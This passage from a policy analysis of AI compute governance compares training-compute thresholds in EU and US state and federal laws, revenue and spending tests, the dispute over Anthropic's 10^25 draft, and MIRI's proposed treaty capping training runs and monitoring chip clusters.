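| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
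| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In practice, much of the capacity goes to users and experiments. A newcomer with just enough chips for one large run would have few left for the experiments needed to choose that run. So the premise holds, and it probably understates what a newcomer needs. But a large stock of chips only raises the limit on what a developer can train, and the developer may still train something mediocre, so the table doesn't rank models.

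### Chips compared with data, algorithms and talent

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than a model's other inputs. They rate each input on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can exclude others from it, whether anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers it has.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
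| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, but the reasons behind them are mostly sound. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. While a chip is working on one customer's job it can't work on another's, and its owner can lock a customer out by disconnecting the machine. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make more. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

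Talent is harder to judge. Governments can count researchers, but measures of how good they are, such as citation counts, favour some fields and older people. Free countries also limit what their governments may do about where researchers work and what they think about. Yet talent can matter more than chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used amounts of data and compute similar to those already available. By contrast, the first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had received large grants from groups that did. Both cases are consistent with the argument that chips are necessary for the strongest models, because other things can be necessary too.

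A finished model is hard to detect because a copy of it is only a file, which a thief can run on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore want some regulation of development as well as use. Control over large clusters is most effective before and during training, and much less effective once the weights have leaked.

### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

The supply chain is narrowest at chip manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for fabricating advanced chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. An accelerator also needs very fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI describes TSMC as essentially controlling the packaging as well.

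In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Much of the remaining processor production went to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. A government that wanted to track AI chip production would therefore learn more from packaging and memory than from processors. Sastry and colleagues thought in early 2024 that supply would be difficult to increase quickly. But packaging capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, so a government can't rely on shortages to limit the supply of AI chips. TSMC remained in control of packaging as capacity grew.

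Chip design is a little less concentrated. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia accounted for 65.5 per cent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025, Google for about 22 per cent, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei for the rest.

Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Nvidia couldn't stop Google by refusing to sell to it, but TSMC probably could.

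Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China in early 2025. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, although they believe the shares are broadly representative. They also found that companies' share of the total rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent, while the share held by governments and universities fell. So the premise about suppliers is well supported. The premise that governments can count the chips is somewhat weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China and assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to unidentified "other" owners.

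### Which limits keep newcomers out

Chips are necessary but not sufficient for building the strongest models, so whoever controls them can stop a developer from training a frontier model but can't ensure that a developer succeeds. Some companies already have something like this power without any law. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies Anthropic while competing with it through its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

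Regulation could leave this distribution of power alone, flatten it or make it steeper, depending on the form of the limit.

| Form of limit | Newcomers | Developers already at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | May build; duties begin at the threshold | May build; must report |
| One cap on training compute for everyone | May build up to the cap | Stop at the same cap, but keep their existing models |
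| Cluster limit with supervised exceptions | Need a supervised site | Carry on under supervision |
| Freeze on chip sales | Can't buy the chips they need | Keep the chips they have |
| Refusal to sell to chosen buyers | Shut out if on the list | Unaffected unless on the list |

A reporting threshold doesn't stop anyone from building a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for duties such as registration because a mistake would mean only a little unnecessary paperwork for some company. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* goes further and argues that dropping thresholds would help the largest companies, because regulators would then demand costly safety tests for every new model and only those companies could afford them. This assumes that regulators would test every model, but they might instead test none, which would suit start-ups.

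A fixed threshold also protects small developers less over time, because computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford a run of a given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Hooker would prefer a moving threshold that each year applies extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked on an index of several measures. That would keep the burden on the leaders, but developers couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered. The method is also unsuitable for a ban, because forbidding the top tenth every year would keep lowering the limit.

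Of the forms in the table, only a cap that applies to everyone holds all developers to the same level, and it does so only for new models. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 460 times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. Grok-3's owner would keep that lead unless the rules also covered the use of existing models. Below the cap, developers would compete on data, methods and talent, which are much harder for governments to control.

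A cluster limit with supervised exceptions is the most likely to entrench the companies already under supervision. They have the sites, staff and lawyers, while a newcomer has to win approval before it can begin. Scher and colleagues' treaty avoids much of this by combining its cluster limit with the training cap, so owners of supervised sites still can't train models above the cap. Without a cap, the supervised companies could keep building stronger models while everyone else waited for approval.

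A freeze on sales would favour the same companies. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to select advertisements and recommend posts. If sales stopped, they could move some of those chips to training, while a start-up would have no spare chips to move. Export controls that refuse chips only to chosen buyers, such as those the United States applies to China, do not restrict other developers.

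How many newcomers a limit excludes also depends on its level. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, a cluster at the American order's threshold of roughly 100,000 H100s would cost $3.5 billion, which almost no newcomer could afford. Sixteen H100s would cost about $560,000, which many start-ups and university departments could afford, so a limit that low would exclude newcomers whom price alone would not.

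Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute. They also point out that governments can use control over chips to widen access, for example by subsidising compute for researchers outside the large companies. Under a cluster limit, a newcomer wouldn't need to own a supervised site if it could rent space in one, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. But the site's owner would have to accept it as a customer, and the owner might be a competitor. A government that wanted to supervise large clusters without protecting their owners from competition would also have to regulate access to them.

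## Laws that use training compute to decide who has duties

The training-compute thresholds enacted in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois are reporting thresholds, not caps. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to publish a safety plan, test the model or report accidents, but may still train it. Executive Order 14110 worked in much the same way. The order is no longer in force, but all three states adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations.

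| Law | Line | Revenue test | Main duties | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the developer can rebut | None | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | The Commission can amend the figure |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties | All: transparency reports and incident reports. Large developers: a published safety framework and summaries of risks from internal use | A state department reviews it every year; the legislature decides |
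| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Follows California | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Figure written into the statute |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Follows California | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Figure written into the statute |

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* compares these definitions and finds no strong technical basis for them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as enacted. The last was Illinois's, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a June 2026 federal draft and had become law by late August.

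### How the laws differ in practice

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, but its developer can avoid the extra duties by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European test is therefore partly relative. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have had this defence in 2023, but an equally capable model released today would have a good one, even though it could help someone do the same harm. The defence concentrates the extra duties on the most advanced models, which is sensible if the worry is about unknown new abilities and less so if it is about a fixed list of dangerous ones.

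California's law has no rebuttal process, but it divides developers by revenue. Its duties are already in effect, according to the National Law Review. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also requires those large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

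California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, as well as the original training run. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, but the broader rule suits developers who use more and more computing power for reinforcement learning. A small company does not appear to become a frontier developer by adapting somebody else's enormous model. The definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold themselves.

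New York's original law also required that the computing cost at least $100 million, and it covered distilled models. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions. Clark estimates that 10^26 FLOP costs about $69 million in chip time. At that price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost floor would have raised the compute threshold somewhat, and raised it further as computing got cheaper. Without the distillation clause, a small model distilled from a large one counts only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

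### A cheap first test

All four laws use compute as a cheap first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer can work out before training whether it has any duties, and small developers don't have to pay for capability tests to learn that they have none.

At Clark's prices, most start-ups cannot afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP could therefore impose duties on small companies that a threshold of 10^26 would exempt.

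A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers would put into training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148. They expect each year to add more models than the year before.

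Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the higher threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, figures that the Center for Data Innovation cites. A constant growth rate between those figures would give about 56 in 2028, towards the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025.

These are counts of models, but most of the work depends on the number of developers. A company with ten models above the threshold can cover them all with one safety framework. The revenue test in the state laws also exempts small companies from the strictest duties, even if falling compute prices let them train a model above the threshold. The number of transparency reports could grow faster than the forecasts imply, because California requires one for each new or substantially modified model, while Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single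 model.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under this rule, their median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That would keep the group small, but a developer would need to know the size of the largest run to apply the rule, and a competitor may well be keeping it secret. A regulator that received confidential reports could publish the figure each year.

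The Center for Data Innovation also complains that a fixed threshold misses models it should catch, such as distilled models and reasoning models that rely on inference compute. Its two complaints have opposite fixes, because raising the threshold would limit the number of models covered, while lowering it would keep up with methods that get the same capability from less compute.

### The federal bills

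In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It used the states' 10^26 threshold but exempted companies with annual revenue of $50 million or less, and it defined large developers as California does, by revenue above $500 million. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

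Obernolte and Trahan's next bill did reach Congress, in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept 10^26 and added tests based on how much a company spends on developing AI. It looks at the previous 36 months and includes a company's affiliates, so a parent company can't slip under the tests by dividing itself up. The tiers in the July version, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out, are cumulative:

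| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

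An auditor only certifies that a large developer follows its own framework, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out. The licensed body that does the outside assessment examines whether the framework and the protections are good enough, and reports to the Commerce Department every six months.

The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Compute would determine only which models the power covers.

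The bill oddly lets a Commerce official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would review it at least every two years and could take algorithmic efficiency into account. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^25, and the official could not lower the threshold in response. The EU's rule is better on this point because the Commission can amend its threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware.

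LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a revision in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision sets a federal minimum, whereas the July version would have barred states from adding their own obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reports.

Some other proposals would impose heavier requirements. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers above a compute threshold submit their models for federal testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin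 and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three serious federal bills under consideration in early December 2026, along with the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The definition of an advanced model would matter far more under a licensing law, because wrongly classifying a model as advanced would delay its release rather than just add paperwork.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 line

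On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes. He said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

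Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb, which would help the big laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

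Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. The top of Kumar and Manning's forecast range is 306 models above that threshold worldwide by the end of 2028, and many of those will come from the same few developers. His claim would be more plausible under a law that also counted every company that fine-tunes someone else's large model.

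A low compute threshold does not harm small firms if a second test exempts them. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, also uses 10^25 FLOP, but it covers only developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

Anthropic's reported replies don't answer Sacks on this point or defend the choice of 10^25. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company also promised a revision, but to the part that would override state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs had called that wording "not precise enough".

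The promise was a response to safety advocates, who thought the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft had a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act but weaker powers over models above the threshold, so a low threshold does not by itself make a law strict.

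### California's review of its definition

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a way to keep the law from gradually covering more and more developers. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the January deadline but no filed report, so the department has not yet recommended whether to keep the 10^26 threshold.

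The law's criteria for the review favour compute over capability. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria, where a capability test does badly, and a cloud company's records can help with verification. The department must also align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so if Congress adopts 10^26, California will have a strong reason to keep it.

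Even a firm recommendation would not change the law until the legislature acted. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This protects developers from sudden changes by an official, but it leaves an outdated figure in force until legislators change it.

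A California report that appeared in November 2026 is separate from this review. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations concern what developers must do, not whether 10^26 is the right threshold, but they would make the definition matter more. Heim and Koessler could tolerate an uncertain threshold because the duties attached to it were modest, and an emergency shutdown would be a much heavier duty.

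### Revenue, spending and capability

Revenue is the easiest alternative to check. Accountants already measure it, a company knows last year's figure before it trains anything, and the figure doesn't depend on number formats or on which training stages are counted. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the models. A company that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties under California's law.

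Spending on research and development is closer to what regulators want to know. A company that spends a billion dollars developing AI is probably attempting something ambitious, whether the money goes on one huge run, thousands of experiments or a large distillation programme. In its announcement of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to large research investments lets smaller firms build technology instead of dealing with unnecessary red tape. The July bill doesn't quite close the gap in the revenue test, though, because a large developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory with no sales would still not be covered.

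Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Google and Meta also use their data centres for other business, so someone would have to decide how much of each centre's cost to count. That decision would make little difference to companies this large, which would pass $10 billion on almost any method, but a company near the $1 billion line could avoid an audit by classifying some engineers as product staff.

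The effect of a fixed dollar threshold also changes over time, in the opposite direction from that of a compute threshold. Inflation slowly makes the sum easier to reach, but each dollar buys more computation every year, so developers can train with more compute before reaching the threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, better known as SB 1047, used both kinds of threshold. It would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year and let a state agency reset the compute figure. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

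The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop it with industry and update it regularly. This definition would cover a small distilled model that could help build a weapon and exempt a large one that couldn't. But capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to run weak tests. Capability works better as a second stage, as in the EU, where the developer of a large model must provide the evidence for an exemption.

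A proposed California ballot measure combined nearly all of these tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* listed measures of scale that included a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 AI staff and training runs above 10^26 operations. To be covered, a company would also have had to control systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). With so many tests, the law would have missed few large companies, but a company would have had trouble predicting whether its next model would exceed the commission's threshold.

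Tests of company size suit rules that apply to companies rather than individual models. Such rules avoid some of the problems of counting compute for each model, such as deciding how to divide the compute that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share. They can also require one safety plan for everything a company builds, including models it never releases. But an efficient newcomer may build a dangerous model before it is rich enough to meet the size test. A compute threshold covers that newcomer if its training run is large enough, which is a good reason to keep light reporting duties for every developer above the threshold and require expensive audits only of companies that also spend heavily.

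## Proposals to forbid large unmonitored clusters

Reporting laws let developers train models of any size. Other proposals would ban the largest training runs and require inspections of every large cluster. The people proposing this mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. They think nobody knows how to control it and that it could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and war. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible has little reason to accept the drawbacks of these proposals.

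### From a ceiling to sixteen chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. He gave no figure for the cap.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, with a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds. Some of the drafting would have caused problems. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training in shorter formats, so, read literally, the treaty would count little of the compute in a modern training run. States must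 declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the draft sets no minimum size. The ban also covers possession and use, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale and had been trained with about twenty times the limit.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also proposes a hard limit on computation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025), proposes a limit on chips instead. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which it describes as twice the number the book calls clearly safe, so the book's limit is eight.

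In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned the website's draft into a longer agreement, the most detailed proposal of its kind. They kept the limits of 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100-equivalents but changed who would enforce them.

### What the agreement forbids

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it |
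| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |

For a training run in the middle band, the developer must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the run's total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an official whitelist. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. The website's draft was less strict, since it treated 30 days without an answer as approval.

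At the prices Clark used for H100s, 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so a start-up could need the signatures of two governments for an experiment of that price. The technical body may make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP.

The limit on further training deals with existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many with weights that anyone could download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so the agreement lets people keep using these models but forbids large improvements to them.

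The hardware rule applies to any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Owners must keep these clusters in declared facilities, which inspectors should be able to reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Each country has 120 days to register its clusters and must then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

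Owners keep their property under these rules. Large data centres stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Even smaller sets of chips can stay anywhere if their owners don't link them into a larger cluster or rotate them between sites to avoid inspection. New chips go straight from the factory to declared facilities. Purchases by member countries are presumed to be approved, but other countries generally can't buy the chips, which gives governments a reason to join.

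The agreement would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

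### Why one limit is not enough

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP does little if inspectors can't find the chips, because they can't measure training runs on them. The hardware limit therefore requires every cluster fast enough to matter for the ban to be kept where inspectors can monitor it.

If governments only banned large unmonitored clusters, the owners of monitored sites could continue to build larger models. Banning all large clusters would prevent this, but it would also shut down existing AI services.

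The compute cap and the hardware limit also depend on each other. If regulators lowered the cap to 10^23 FLOP, sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days instead of two years. To restore the two-year delay, regulators would have to cut the hardware limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents, which a single newer chip can exceed. They could therefore lower the cap only slightly later on without restricting equipment that individuals own.

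Better algorithms would also force the limit down. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume from past trends, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one within three years to give the same protection. They say they are not excited about restricting research into better algorithms, but they see no other way to keep the hardware limit at a level governments can enforce.

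Deciding which research to ban would be hard. The website's version of *Article VIII* covered any improvement to frontier methods that raised capability or efficiency, along with all research into AI beyond machine learning. The later text covers only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. This leaves ordinary researchers alone, but it may miss much of what it is meant to stop. The transformer would obviously count as dramatic, since it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate the proposal cites. A 5 per cent improvement would not count, even though 23 such improvements would together produce a threefold saving.

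Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A determined government could keep track of that many people, but stopping ideas from spreading is harder. Scher and colleagues cite American export controls on cryptography as a precedent, but the United States failed to contain RSA.

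### Why sixteen

The main reason is training time. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so people with unmonitored chips can do the small-scale training that the agreement permits anyway. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take them two years, which makes the prohibited training impractical.

The limit also spares hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals owned that many. A few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. This protection weakens as chips improve, since seven of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in late 2026 already exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The ban on designing better chips would slow that change. It is also meant to prevent the development of more efficient chips, which draw less power and are easier to hide.

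Small clusters are hard to find, which is a reason not to set the limit lower. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A limit of 16 chips is already well below that. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The team hopes that a two-year training run would be so unusual that someone might notice it.

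One hidden cluster slightly above the limit isn't much of a threat. Fifty H100s would need almost eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting model would be far behind those already in use. Many hidden clusters would be more worrying if they could train one model together, and the limit on memory is meant to make that harder.

Governments wouldn't have to find everything at once. In their notes on the hardware rule, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then move on to those above 10,000. An appendix sets out a fuller schedule:

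| Clusters larger than | Under monitoring by | Time for a cluster of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The appendix contradicts the agreement's text, which allows 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips. The longer schedule is more realistic, and it is safer than it looks. A cluster of just under 1,000 chips could go unmonitored until day 100, long enough to perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Clusters just under 10,000 chips could perform the same amount by day 10, and those just under 100 could perform about 6 × 10^24 in two years. So if the authorities met the schedule, any single cluster could perform less than 10^25 FLOP in a secret run before its deadline, which is less than a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

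The paper acknowledges that a slower start gives states more time to hide chips. It compares this approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

### Why the limit is on training and not on use

Miotti's draft would have banned the use of large models as well as their development. Scher and colleagues would let people use any existing model, partly to keep the benefits and partly because use is much harder to control than development. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

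He says the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have a total of about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hold such a model. The limit of 16 would therefore not stop someone from running a dangerous model once they had a copy.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because even an honest government couldn't prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy. Developers spread copies of the weights over many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. Barnett concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they would have to watch what people do with AI on monitored chips and search for much smaller clusters.

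He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one, even if it is harmless in itself. This definition affects whether existing models can stay in use. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own research. AI companies are trying hard to change that, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team mentions OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Once AI systems can do this research well, rules about what human researchers may do will achieve much less, so a later agreement will have to control more, including the use of models that already exist.

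### Whether the line is too low

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Under the proposal's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to match that training run, and 64 would still need 250. Models trained with that much compute have not caused a catastrophe, so a critic can reasonably ask why the limit on unmonitored clusters shouldn't be several times higher.

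The MIRI team agrees that the frontier models it considered were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues mainly from uncertainty about how much compute superintelligence requires. Scaling laws can't resolve this uncertainty because they hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The comparison leaves out the downside of braking, which is large for AI.

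A more concrete argument is that developers will be able to do more with 10^24 FLOP by the time an agreement comes into force, which the team imagines happening one or two years after the proposal. If methods improved threefold each year, a 10^24 FLOP run two years later would be equivalent to one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods, still about 55 times less compute than Grok 4 used. An improvement of about 22-fold a year would close the gap in two years. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so by the time the cap applied, it could be far below the present frontier or roughly level with it.

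The cap could also be too high. Scher and colleagues point out that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. The MIRI team describes its choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. It is also gambling that secret research won't later make 10^22 FLOP enough.

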